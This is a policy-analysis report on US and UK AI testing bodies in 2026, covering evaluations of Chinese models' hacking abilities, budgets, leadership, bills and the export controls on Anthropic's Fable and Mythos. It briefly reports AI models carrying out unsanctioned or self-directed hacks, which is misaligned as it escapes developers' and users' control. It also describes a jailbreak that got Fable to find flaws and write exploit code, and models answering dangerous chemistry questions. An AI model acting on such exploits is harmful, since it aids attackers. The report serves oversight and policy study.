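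In one test, Kimi K3 attacked The Last Ones, a simulated company network with about 20 machines. The full attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. It completed the attack in one of ten attempts, while the two most reliable American models had completed it in six and seven. On ExploitBench, Kimi K3 never managed to run arbitrary code on the target, the most serious outcome, while the best American models did so on about 20 of 41 tasks.

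UK AISI and CAISI concluded that Kimi K3 could attack small, poorly defended networks on its own if someone told it to and gave it a way in. The model's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of the attacks in the tests. The test network was easier to attack than a real one, because nobody was defending it and its designers had deliberately left a path for the attacker.

The evaluation fits both aims that people attribute to the center. It measures how far China is from the frontier, and it gives defenders warning of a tool that no one could recall after release. The British institute also took part and had no reason to advertise American models, which makes a purely promotional motive less likely.

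Z.ai announced on 14 August that its next model, GLM-5.3, was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws that the company would hold back the weights for two weeks while it tested and strengthened its controls, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). NIST lists an assessment of GLM-5.3 from after Z.ai released the weights. The delay was short, but it counts against Lutnick's suggestion that only foreign developers are careless.

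### A chemistry benchmark from a private partner

On 28 October 2026 Scale AI, which sells data and testing services to AI developers and governments, released DualChem, a benchmark it developed with the center. According to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026), the two had announced their research agreement in February 2025, before Lutnick's changes, and the government chose chemistry as the benchmark's subject.

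DualChem is a chemistry benchmark of 600 questions that a legitimate chemist might ask but that could also help someone make something dangerous. Earlier chemistry benchmarks mostly contained openly harmful requests. Experts wrote DualChem's questions, and reviewers with PhD-level knowledge checked them. Scale wanted to know how much a novice could gain from a model's answers and whether models refuse when they should.

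Scale tested about 30 frontier models, which answered about half the chemistry questions correctly. The best reached roughly 67%. More worrying, the models' assessments of how dangerous a question was often differed from those of experts, and the models usually answered even when they identified a possible harmful use. They did not refuse more often when the risk was high and the benefit low, although the researchers had expected them to.

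This is safety research, and it deals with one of the "demonstrable risks" on Lutnick's list. But Scale's policy chief told FedScoop that the company could build similar tests in any field the government cared about, which gives Scale a commercial interest in showing that such tests are needed. The government could reduce the effect of that interest by publishing its own analysis of the results.

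### The instruction to stop publishing

On 9 June 2026 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that Trump administration officials had told the center to pause its public reports on AI models. According to Gizmodo's summary of the *Journal* story, *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, was one of the officials who gave the instruction. The pause would last while the administration carried out an executive order on advanced AI that Trump had signed a week earlier.

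The *Journal* linked the instruction to growing concern that people could use advanced models, including Anthropic's Mythos, for cyberattacks or biological weapons. The center would keep testing models internally and working with other agencies. The *Journal* relied on unnamed sources, and the White House did not confirm the instruction. A spokeswoman said only that many agencies contributed to Trump's AI policy.

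The reported concern is reasonable. A public account of what a model can do may show attackers which model to use and what to try. But it also helps companies defend themselves and lets outsiders judge whether a developer's safeguards work. The British institute handles this by withholding its most sensitive methods and publishing many of its conclusions, while the instruction, as the *Journal* described it, was much broader.

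Senator Ted Budd, a Republican from North Carolina, objected first. On 26 June, Budd (2026) wrote to Cairncross and to Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, asking them to let the center publish its research "to the extent possible". He agreed that the government needed to protect critical infrastructure, and he wanted the center to work alongside the National Security Agency. *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (Office of Senator Ted Budd, 2026) put the request more strongly.

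The people restricting openness cited security. Budd, an official who wanted America to win the AI race, argued for more openness, mostly on grounds of competitiveness. He wrote that the center's reports had shown how Chinese models compared with American ones and had helped businesses avoid "unsafe Chinese platforms". He also thought open findings helped American researchers and developers.

Representative Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee on competition with the Chinese Communist Party, wrote to Lutnick on 13 August. He complained that the center no longer published results on propaganda and censorship in Chinese models, although the Action Plan had told it to study these (House Select Committee on the CCP Democrats, 2026). He asked whether the center would test for propaganda and censorship in future, and asked Lutnick to justify the reported block on model assessments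 and the reported removal of documents about the center's testing agreements with companies.

Khanna was right that the center had stopped publishing propaganda results, but the June instruction cannot be why it first stopped. The center published them for DeepSeek in September 2025 and for Kimi K2 Thinking in December. They were already missing from the V4 Pro evaluation of 1 May, five weeks before the *Journal*'s report. Staff may have decided that hacking mattered more, or someone may have already told them to stop.

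### Which reports stopped

CAISI (2026) released its assessment of GLM-5.2 on 17 July, and the joint report on Kimi K3 followed within a week. Khanna's letter asking about the block on publishing also cited the Kimi K3 findings. The Associated Press's statement in November 2026 that the center "has stopped publishing its research" is therefore wrong if taken literally. The story, published by ABC News as *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), dates the first questions from Congress to August and says they were about reports on how safely AI systems performed.

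| Kind of publication | June 2025 to May 2026 | June to November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluations of Chinese models | 3 | 3 |
| Evaluations devoted to an American model | 0 | 0 |
| Results on Chinese government narratives | In 2 of the 3 evaluations | Missing from the GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 reports |
| Guidance on methods and incidents | Continued | Continued |

The instruction had little apparent effect on the center's publication record. The GLM-5.2 assessment came 11 weeks after the V4 Pro evaluation, a shorter gap than the 20 weeks between the V4 Pro evaluation and the one before it. Officials may have lifted the pause by mid-July, exempted Chinese models from it, or begun to approve reports one at a time. No official has explained which.

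An exemption for Chinese models would fit the evidence best. It would explain why the center kept publishing reports on them while Khanna and the Associated Press heard that it could not publish its assessments. The instruction would then have stopped only reports on American models, and the list would show no gap because the center had published none of those since its renaming. Reports still in preparation in June may never have come out.

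Part of this pattern has an innocent explanation. The center can download and test a Chinese open-weight model without asking anyone, but testing a closed American model before release requires the cooperation of its developer, who may expect confidentiality. The fear of helping attackers explains less, since the center published Mythos Preview's hacking scores about five weeks after the *Journal* linked the instruction to growing concern about the misuse of such models.

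Confidentiality cannot be the whole explanation either. The British institute also depends on voluntary access, yet in 2026 it published a report on GPT-6 Astra's unsanctioned attacks in simulations. The American center published its findings on OpenAI's o1 in December 2024, under an agreement that was no more binding. The Trump administration could have asked developers to accept the same openness. Instead, the government told the American public more about the weaknesses of Chinese models than about those of American models, which were more capable.

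## Money, staff, leaders and legal footing

In 2026 the British institute had five to eight times the budget of the American center, which may partly explain the difference in what they published.

### Six times or eight times

Congress gave the US center up to $10 million for fiscal 2026, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). The center also has a $10 million loan from the Technology Modernization Fund, which finances federal agencies' technology projects. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* divides the loan evenly over two years and so puts the center's 2026 funding at about $15 million.

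In June 2025, four months after the British institute's renaming, the chancellor, Rachel Reeves, pledged £240 million for it in a spending review, as Pinsent Masons noted. The government's wider £2 billion for AI runs from 2026–27 to 2029–30, according to the trade publication Highways Magazine. If the institute's money covers the same four years, it averages £60 million a year. That is about $80 million at the rate used in Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*, which converts £120 million to $161 million.

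Two published comparisons of the budgets disagree, mostly because one leaves out the loan. The Associated Press story on ABC News puts the American budget at about one-eighth of the British one, $10 million against $80 million. Transformer puts British funding at "almost six times" the American. Including the loan raises the American figure to $15 million and lowers the ratio to 5.3. The remaining difference could come from a slightly higher British figure or a different exchange rate. If the £240 million covered only three years, the ratios would be about eleven without the loan and seven with it, so a four-year period fits both reports better.

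The lower ratio better reflects what the two bodies could spend in 2026. But the US center's budget will fall by a third when the loan runs out unless Congress or the administration replaces the money, so the higher ratio better reflects the funding it can count on.

The funding gap between the UK institute and the US center is likely to widen. On 24 October 2026 the British government announced another £120 million for the institute to test new AI systems and develop technical standards. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) lists the sum without a timeframe, although it lists £10 million "per year" for a new program of research on AI and jobs. If the £120 million were spread over the same four years as the earlier pledge, the two together would average £90 million a year, or about $120 million, which is 12 times the US center's appropriation.

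The same package contained an extra £60 million for the Sovereign AI Fund, which invests in British AI companies. The institute received twice as much new money as the fund, so the British government was not moving money from risk testing to industrial promotion. The package also included £165 million for protection against biological threats and £130 million for two cyber defense projects. The Treasury justified the security spending partly on economic grounds, saying it would give investors "confidence to build here".

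The American figures show no such move either. They all date from after the renaming, so they cannot show whether it led to a cut. They do show that testing frontier models was a very small item in federal spending. Congress sets the appropriation, so it shares responsibility for the amount with the administration.

### Fewer people, and a limit on hiring

Transformer reports that the British institute has more than three times as many staff as the US center. Based on Transformer's funding ratio, the British institute has somewhat less than twice as much money per employee. Some of that money goes to outside researchers as grants, so the gap in money available to each employee is probably smaller.

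Transformer also describes the US center's staff as some of the strongest technical talent in Washington. Paul Christiano, who used to lead alignment work at OpenAI, is the center's head of AI safety. That post still existed in mid-2026, a year after Howard Lutnick removed "safety" from the center's name. The Associated Press reported in November that the center had lost staff, but did not say how many or why.

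Since before the renaming dispute, government pay and recruitment rules have made it hard for NIST to compete with AI companies for staff. Federal law therefore lets NIST's director appoint up to 15 technical experts outside those rules.

The difference in size may affect what developers learn about their own models. According to Transformer, OpenAI's report on GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's report on Mythos and Fable both list several vulnerabilities found by the British institute and none found by the US center. The US center may have found fewer because it had fewer staff, or it may have reported its findings in confidence.

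### Four American leaders

Elizabeth Kelly, the US center's first director, left in early 2025, soon after President Trump took office. New administrations often replace senior officials, so her departure is weak evidence of a change in purpose. The events of April 2026 are stronger evidence.

That month the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a former researcher at OpenAI and Anthropic, and then dropped him. Transformer reported that the White House removed Burns four days into the job. *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (Mitchell, 2026) gives the department's milder account, in which Burns was still completing the hiring process when officials picked someone else, and the department had decided to "move in a different direction".

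The trade publication MeriTalk, citing the *Washington Post*, reports that this happened because the White House had realized that Burns used to work for Anthropic. The company was then in a dispute with the administration. It had refused to let the Pentagon use its technology without restrictions, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had declared it a supply chain risk.

The reported objection to Burns was about Anthropic in particular. There was also a reasonable argument that a director should not judge a recent employer's models, but it would apply equally to staff who came from OpenAI, and the center kept Christiano. The episode is good evidence that the White House would let a quarrel with one company decide who ran the testing, but it does little to show that the White House wanted less testing.

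Chris Fall, who had directed the Energy Department's Office of Science in Trump's first term, replaced Burns. A department spokesman said Fall would help ensure that America "leads the world in evaluating frontier AI models" and in standards that protect national and economic security. The spokesman was describing a competition to test models best, which a country could win by reducing risk.

Fall resigned after three months. A Commerce official told Axios (*Scoop*) that the appointment was always meant to be temporary. The department's April statement, as Mitchell quotes it, had called Fall the "next Director" without mentioning a short term. Arvind Raman, a former Purdue University engineering dean who had become NIST's director on 30 June, took over as acting head. The department expected to name a permanent director within weeks, but the center still had none in November.

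Raman's appointment is little evidence of the US center's purpose, because the head of a parent agency normally fills such a gap. The length of the gap matters more, because Raman also has to run all of NIST, and an acting director is in a weak position to argue with the White House or make long-term promises to recruits.

The Associated Press also reported in November, citing two unnamed former officials, that the administration had recently asked the center's officials to report informally to a White House office. Critics feared that the White House might alter or suppress findings to suit the technology industry. Others hoped that the center would gain prominence, and perhaps money. Both outcomes are plausible, but there is more evidence so far for the critics' fear, since the White House had already told the center in June to stop publishing assessments of models.

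### From signals intelligence to the prime minister's office

The British institute also changed leaders, but without a public quarrel. In September 2025 a former chief AI officer of GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, became the institute's interim director, according to Transformer. The choice fits the new name, because a security agency's AI specialist would probably care most about hostile states and cyberattacks.

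This background does not appear to have narrowed the institute's interests. The *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which the institute published three months after the appointment, covers autonomous behavior and human influence, among other subjects. The present directors, Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell, wrote the November 2026 letter warning the prime minister about losing control of AI.

Jade Leung had more influence than most agency staff. She was both the institute's chief technology officer and the prime minister's adviser on AI, so one of the people who knew the test results best could raise them with the head of government. According to Transformer, the institute's links across government, including with the National Cyber Security Centre, gave it more influence than the US center had.

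Leung's two posts also combined testing AI with promoting it, work the government had split between separate units in February 2025. When she gave up both posts at the end of September 2026, for personal reasons, the junior minister Kanishka Narayan thanked her for building the institute, for an AI deal with Ukraine and for setting up "AI Growth Zones", according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026). The arrangement gave the institute a say at the top of government, but it also meant that one of its leaders had an interest in the growth of the industry it tested.

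Leung stayed on as the institute's vice-chair and as security adviser to the government's AI Taskforce, a different body from the taskforce that became the institute in 2023. The Cabinet Office said the prime minister would get a new AI adviser in due course. Two months later Andy Burnham read out the directors' warning to MPs, so the institute could still reach him without her. But that access depends on who holds a few posts and whether the prime minister wants to listen.

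### Bodies without a law

British ministers and the Biden White House created the two institutes by announcement, without legislation. The US center still lacks formal authorization from Congress, according to FedScoop. Peter Kyle and Howard Lutnick could therefore change the institutes' names and tasks without a vote, and a future minister or commerce secretary could do the same.

The lack of a law also means that neither body can impose requirements. Congress sets the US center's funding each year, but this does not define the center's tasks or guarantee that it will exist the following year.

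Members of Congress from both parties have tried to pass bills that would give the center a legal basis. According to MeriTalk, the idea builds on recommendations from the previous Congress's bipartisan AI task force. Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican who helped lead that task force, has sponsored several of the bills.

### The AI Security and Innovation Act

Obernolte introduced the narrowest bill on 18 June 2026 with Republican and Democratic co-sponsors. It would write the center into law and rename it the Center for AI Security and Innovation (CAISI). The new name would replace "Standards" with "Security", which is also in the British institute's name.

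The US House of Representatives' *AI Security and Innovation Act* (2026) would also write the competitive purpose into law, giving the center's aim as "continued United States leadership" in AI research, development and evaluation. The summary in the House Science Committee's *H.R. 9363, AI Security and Innovation Act* puts more weight on identifying and reducing the risks of AI. The two descriptions are compatible, but a future director could cite US leadership to justify much work that has nothing to do with those risks.

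The bill would authorize up to $20 million a year from 2027 to 2032, twice the current appropriation, but Congress would have to provide the money separately. Obernolte called the figure "insufficient" and proposed $100 million, then withdrew the amendment. He also proposed and then withdrew an amendment to remove the cap on technical experts, saying that nobody yet knew the right number.

Procedure seems to have mattered more than opposition. Two people familiar with the discussions told Transformer that a House rule bars such bills from exceeding a $20 million ceiling set by the Appropriations Committee. The Science Committee's Republican chairman, Brian Babin, said he wanted a higher figure but did not want to endanger the bill. His committee approved the bill unanimously on 25 June.

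If the bill passed, the center could do roughly what it does now, with a more secure position and a little more money. Transformer argues that a law would protect it from a hostile administration and help it recruit. The bill also calls for a study of whether to move the center out of NIST. Some lawmakers have considered other departments, such as Energy, because the Commerce Department's main job is to promote economic growth, which could conflict with a finding that a product is dangerous.

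The bill has since stalled. Saxena (2026) reported on 17 September, in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, that none of the eleven bills had reached the House floor.

### The Great American AI Act

Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, had published a much larger draft on 2 June. The US House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026) would give the center $100 million a year for three years, let it charge large developers and auditors fees, and remove the cap of 15 experts. It incorporates an older bipartisan proposal, the Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026).

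The draft lists 27 duties for the center. Many come from Lutnick's instructions or the Action Plan, including assessing foreign competitors and supporting American leadership in international standards. The list omits fighting foreign regulation and restores the labeling of AI-generated content, which Lutnick had left out.

Loss of control also reappears in the definition of "catastrophic risk". The term means a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than $1 billion of damage, by helping someone make a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user.

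The center would license private auditors, set rules on their conflicts of interest and review their reports, so it would not have to judge every model itself. Auditors would check whether a developer had reduced catastrophic risk to an acceptable level, which the draft defines as one outweighed by the model's expected benefits. This standard is weak in that a model with very large expected benefits could pass despite a considerable chance of disaster. Developers would need an auditor but, as Transformer notes, would not have to follow the auditor's recommendations.

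Other clauses would require the White House to include the center's director in any discussion among agencies about AI policy, and would let the director send recommendations straight to the National Security Council. The center could not publish what a company had shared with it unless the company agreed, and no government could use that information to regulate the company. Companies might therefore share more, while the public could learn even less about American models.

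The draft would also give the center a fairly weak legal footing. The commerce secretary would have to appoint a director within three months of setting up the center, which would rule out a long initial vacancy, but the director would have no fixed term. The whole section would expire after three years.

The draft ran into trouble over another provision, which would override many state AI laws. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) called the draft the best federal framework for frontier AI safety yet proposed, but judged that, as written, it would do more harm than good because of the state laws that would be lost. Most Democrats also thought the override was too broad. Transformer reported in the summer that this had all but ended the draft's chances in the current Congress, and that its sponsors were trying to pass parts of it separately.

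### Bills that could block a model

One of those parts became the FRONTIER Act, which Obernolte, Trahan and four colleagues introduced on 23 July, according to the Office of Representative Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026). The bill went further than the proposal it came from. It would have let the commerce secretary suspend a model's development or deployment in some cases, according to the policy newsletter Policy Gradients. It would have overridden new state laws only on a few subjects, such as audits and incident reports.

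Other members of Congress wanted emergency powers without a new system of audits. That same week, a House bill was introduced that would let the government shut down or restrict risky models, after an OpenAI model carried out a hack on its own (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack*). In September, Senator John Kennedy promised a similar bill, and Senator Bernie Sanders wanted to ban superintelligence. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal pressed for a vote on their own safety bill (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*). The Senate had no timetable for any of them (Stanciuc, 2026, *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*).

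By December three detailed proposals were competing. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that all three would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department that could block dangerous models, and would leave stronger state laws in place. Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive, with no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Both bills rely on private auditors.

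The SAFE AI Act would change the center most. It would put government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before the companies used them, even internally. The center could limit how fast a developer's models gained new abilities and require a given level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues conclude that it could in effect ban fully automated AI research. The center began with no power over releases, and the Act would give it more control over AI development than any Western government has yet sought in a bill.

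| Proposal | Effect on the center or on models | Status |
|---|---|---|
| AI Security and Innovation Act | Puts the center into law, with $20 million a year | Passed committee on 25 June 2026; no House vote by 17 September |
| Great American AI Act | Has the center license auditors, with $100 million a year | Discussion draft of 2 June; sponsors pursuing parts separately |
| FRONTIER Act | Lets a Commerce regulator block models | Introduced on 23 July; Trahan has since revised it |
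| MONITOR Act | Requires approval before release | Introduced in the Senate; not law on 4 December |
| SAFE AI Act | Lets the center limit the pace of development | Discussion draft; not law on 4 December |

The stronger bills have little support. Obernolte has not formally joined the revised FRONTIER Act, though Trahan says they are still talking. The SAFE AI Act has one Republican backer, Celeste Maloy of Utah. The act would give the commerce secretary emergency power to halt a model almost at once, but most of its other measures would take 18 months to start.

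Time is also short, because any bill not passed lapses when the current Congress ends in early January 2027. Sponsors would then have to reintroduce their bills in a Congress under Democratic control, and a Republican president could veto them.

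## Who decided when dangerous models appeared in 2026

In June 2026, a year after he took "safety" out of the US center's name, Howard Lutnick ordered Anthropic to stop giving foreigners access to its two newest models, and the company withdrew them worldwide. According to *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026), the US government had never before explicitly limited the release of a frontier model. The order came from an administration that had promised to free AI companies from regulation, so it is a good case for judging what the renaming meant in practice. That judgment depends largely on whether officials acted on the center's tests.

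| Date in 2026 | Decision | Who made it | Legal power | Part played by the center's tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April | Limit Mythos to chosen partners | Anthropic, consulting security agencies | None needed | None reported |
| 5 May | Test models from three more developers | The center and the companies | Voluntary agreements | The purpose of the agreements |
| 2 June | Create classified tests and a voluntary review | President Trump | Executive order | The order does not name the center |
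| 12 June | Control exports of Mythos 5 and Fable 5 | Trump and Lutnick | Export control law | Disputed |
| 26 and 30 June | Ease the controls, then lift them | Lutnick, after other agency heads agreed | Export control law | The center helped reject the first fixes |
| June to July | Delay the general release of GPT-5.6 | OpenAI, at the White House's request | None | Unclear |
| 4 August | Adopt the voluntary review | The White House and leading developers | Voluntary framework | Not public |
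| 29 September | Agree on a safety pact | Trump and leading developers | Voluntary pact | None reported |

### Anthropic limits Mythos

Mythos, which Anthropic released in April, could find unknown flaws in software and link them into working attacks on its own. Anthropic chose not to offer it to the public. It gave Mythos to 12 American technology and finance companies through a program called Glasswing, so that they could repair their systems before hackers found the same flaws. Anthropic added about 40 software companies after consulting US security agencies.

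No law let the government choose these partners, but Anthropic submitted a list of 111 organizations, many of them abroad, and the administration approved it. Anthropic later told officials that it had added about 50 more, according to a *Washington Post* report that Herrera and Nolan summarize. One was a South Korean telecommunications company that officials suspected of ties to China. A source close to Anthropic said it had quickly cut off a telecommunications company when the government asked. The longer list still damaged officials' trust, and the National Security Agency (NSA) was pressing for emergency export controls before Anthropic released its next models.

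Anthropic was also fighting the government in court over the Pentagon's decision to label it a supply chain risk. On 17 April its chief executive, Dario Amodei, met the White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles, and the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, which Axios took as a sign that relations were improving. Bessent led the administration's response to Mythos, largely because attackers might use the model against the financial system. Herrera and Nolan do not mention the center in their account of these decisions.

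### Three more developers agree to tests

On 5 May the center announced testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. It had also renegotiated its 2024 agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic to reflect Lutnick's instructions and the Action Plan, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*. The center could now examine new models from all five companies before and after release, though only because the companies had agreed.

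The announcement also revealed that the center had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models (Edwards, 2026, *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies*). By then it had published only a handful. Developers often gave the center versions of their models with weaker safeguards or none. Under the new agreements, the center could test in classified settings, and experts from other agencies could take part.

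Later that month the Commerce Department removed the section of its website about the three new agreements and gave no reason, according to Transformer. The removal did not by itself cancel the agreements. The department may have removed the section because officials were already drafting an order that gave other agencies the lead on testing, but nobody has confirmed this.

### The order of 2 June

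Trump signed that order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), on 2 June. It gave the Treasury, the NSA and the federal cybersecurity agency, CISA, 60 days to develop classified tests of AI models' hacking abilities and a voluntary system for reviewing the strongest models. The agencies had to consult the commerce secretary, who would act through NIST's director. The center does not appear in the order, although it had been doing this kind of testing since 2024.

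The most important technical decision went to the NSA's director, who determines which models count as "covered frontier models". Trump told the director to consult the national cyber director, the president's science adviser, the head of CISA and, where appropriate, other Pentagon officials, but named no one from the Commerce Department.

Under the voluntary system, a developer could give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, and officials would help choose those partners. An earlier draft had allowed up to 90 days, and some in the industry wanted 14, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). The commerce secretary's consulting role was a late addition, without which the center's parent department would have had no formal part in the system.

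The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes the order as continuing an apparent shift from AI safety to AI security. It warns that the review could miss dangers if developers declined to take part or if 30 days proved too short. Trump also provided no new money. Three days after the order, he issued a memorandum on military and intelligence uses of AI that required the systems those agencies adopt to be "controllable". The review of models for everyone else covered only hacking, so it did not check whether they were controllable.

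Trump also wrote that nothing in the section on model releases authorized a mandatory license or permit. A White House official later cited this clause as a bar on compulsory approval, but it limits only what officials may do under that section. Another clause preserves agencies' existing powers under other laws, and Lutnick used one of those powers ten days later.

### The withdrawal of Fable

On 9 June Anthropic released two versions of one new model. Fable 5 was for general use and had strong safeguards against hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer, and only trusted Glasswing partners could use it. The US government and the British institute had helped test Fable's safeguards before the launch, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). A source close to the company told Axios that Anthropic had notified officials of the release date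 several times and that they had not objected.

Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, then found a jailbreak, a way of wording requests that got Fable to identify software flaws its safeguards should have stopped it from discussing. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the problem on 11 June during a White House call about something else. Officials sent him to Bessent, and he told Bessent that the hacking abilities of all frontier models worried him. At least five more companies called senior officials that evening and the next morning, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

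The administration acted within a day. An Anthropic source told Axios that officials called at 1 p.m. on 12 June and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down. Lutnick called Amodei at Trump's direction, and Lutnick's letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. According to a US official in Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026), Amodei called back that night after realizing that the letter would force Anthropic to take the models offline, and Lutnick replied that this was the goal. The models were offline by about 10 p.m.

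In the letter, Lutnick cited the risk that military intelligence agencies in China, Russia or other countries of concern would use the models, according to a Reuters story in the Miami Herald. He didn't explain why that risk was urgent. David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, said publicly that the jailbreak made a "cyber weapon" usable, that officials had asked Anthropic to fix it or withdraw the model, and that Anthropic had refused. Anthropic replied that officials had offered only verbal evidence of a narrow problem.

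Anthropic later tested its claim that Fable had revealed nothing special. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that weaker models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could find the same flaws. Amazon's researchers had also got Fable to write code that exploited one of the flaws, and every model Anthropic tried could do the same, even its small Haiku 4.5. Anthropic had an interest in this result, but Katie Moussouris, the head of a security company, reached a similar view after Anthropic showed her Amazon's report. She said the researchers had asked questions that ordinary defenders would ask. If a Chinese model could already do the same work, withdrawing Fable did little to keep that particular ability from China.

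Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export control bureau, defended the decision before a House committee in July. According to S&P Global (2026), he said it "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's evaluation of the risks. When members asked whether his bureau had done that analysis, he said assessing models was the center's job. He did not say that the center had recommended the controls. The departments of State, Defense and Energy normally review export licenses, but Kessler said this kind of letter did not need their approval.

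### What the controls prohibited

Lutnick told Anthropic that it needed a license for four kinds of transfer, which Cyber Security News' *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic’s Claude Mythos 5* lists:

- sending either model out of the United States
- sending it from one foreign country to another
- passing it on within a foreign country
- releasing it to a foreign national inside the United States.

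The last item, which lawyers call a "deemed export", applied to anyone who was neither a US citizen nor a lawful permanent resident, including many of Anthropic's staff. Violations could bring criminal and civil penalties. Americans could legally have kept using both models, but Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it blocked access for everyone. Its other models stayed available.

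None of the four items covers training. Anthropic could keep the two models on its computers, and its American staff could build a successor. The controls could slow research only by keeping foreign researchers from using the company's best tool. A forum post, *Concerning macrostrategic implications of Fable 5 export controls*, asserts that Anthropic suspended its own access as well as the public's. It cites an informal estimate by employees that Mythos sped up the company's research about four times, and an estimate of 1.55 times by the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt. On Greenblatt's figure, two weeks without the model would have set research back about five days, or less because staff could use the older Opus 4.8 instead.

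The legal basis was new. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that Lutnick relied partly on a 2018 law that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. He also used a regulation that lets the department notify a company that a particular export needs a license because military intelligence users might obtain it. The department had often sent these notices, called "is-informed" letters, to stop chip sales to particular Chinese customers. This one covered every foreigner in the world, a breadth that Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* calls unprecedented.

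To defend the order in court, the government would have to show that a model is a controlled technology and that answering a foreigner's prompt amounts to exporting it. The second claim is harder to prove, since the user receives only an answer, not the model's weights. The department had also advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of cloud software was not an export. In January 2026 the House passed a bill to bring remote access under export law, which suggests that members thought the government did not yet have that power.

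The government's best reply is that distillation, in which a rival trains its own model on another model's answers, might transfer some of the technology itself if the rival collects enough answers. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* objects that the existing rules treat a similar case differently. Giving a foreigner in the United States a finished program does not count as a deemed export, even though engineers can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it.

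Lawyers disagreed about how weak the order's legal basis was. Rozenshtein (2026) wrote in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* that the legal framework was at least plausible on its face. Charlie Bullock of LawAI told Herrera and Nolan that the letter was on "very shaky legal ground". A customer with employees in Canada sued on 23 June. Lutnick lifted the controls a week later, which made a ruling on the merits less likely.

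### How the controls ended

Anthropic sent engineers to Washington, where Chris Fall, then the center's director, held technical meetings while Lutnick was at the G7 summit in France. According to the US official who spoke to Axios, Anthropic wanted to show that it had already solved the problem. The center and the NSA judged its changes inadequate, so the company made more. This is the clearest reported case in which the center's judgment affected what happened to a model.

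On 26 June Lutnick let a list of approved organizations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees use Mythos 5. Fable still required a license. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that he reserved the right to change the terms, and to revise the list "at any time". On 30 June he withdrew the license requirement for both models, and Fable returned the next day.

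Anthropic's main fix was a new classifier, a smaller AI system that detects and blocks dangerous requests. It stopped the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time, but it also blocked more harmless requests during ordinary programming. The classifier therefore made the product less convenient for users while giving the government protection against a method that may not have been very dangerous.

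The center's conclusion is unclear. Anthropic wrote that the center's researchers had tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". If the researchers thought this of the old safeguards, their results gave little support to the order of 12 June. But they may have thought the old safeguards were strong overall with one gap that needed closing, which would also fit the official's account. The center could settle the question by publishing its tests, but the White House had told it that same month to stop publishing assessments of models.

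The government did gain better access. Anthropic promised to let officials test important new models and their safeguards before broad release, to provide computing power and staff for the tests, and to tell officials quickly about serious jailbreaks. The promises were voluntary, but the company made them just after losing its two best products for 18 days.

### GPT-5.6 waits

OpenAI's next model, GPT-5.6, was almost ready while the controls on Anthropic were still in force. The Office of the National Cyber Director and the White House science office asked OpenAI to limit the release, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). On 24 June OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, discussed the model with Lutnick, who wanted to be sure that every relevant part of the government had tested and approved it. The Information reports that on the same day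 Altman told his staff the government had asked for a staggered release.

Two days later OpenAI gave GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. OpenAI described this as voluntary, unlike Anthropic's case, as Fortune (2026) noted. No law required OpenAI to wait, but it had just seen what could happen to a company that did not cooperate. It complied but objected to the process, saying in a statement carried by DW that such government access should not become "the long-term default".

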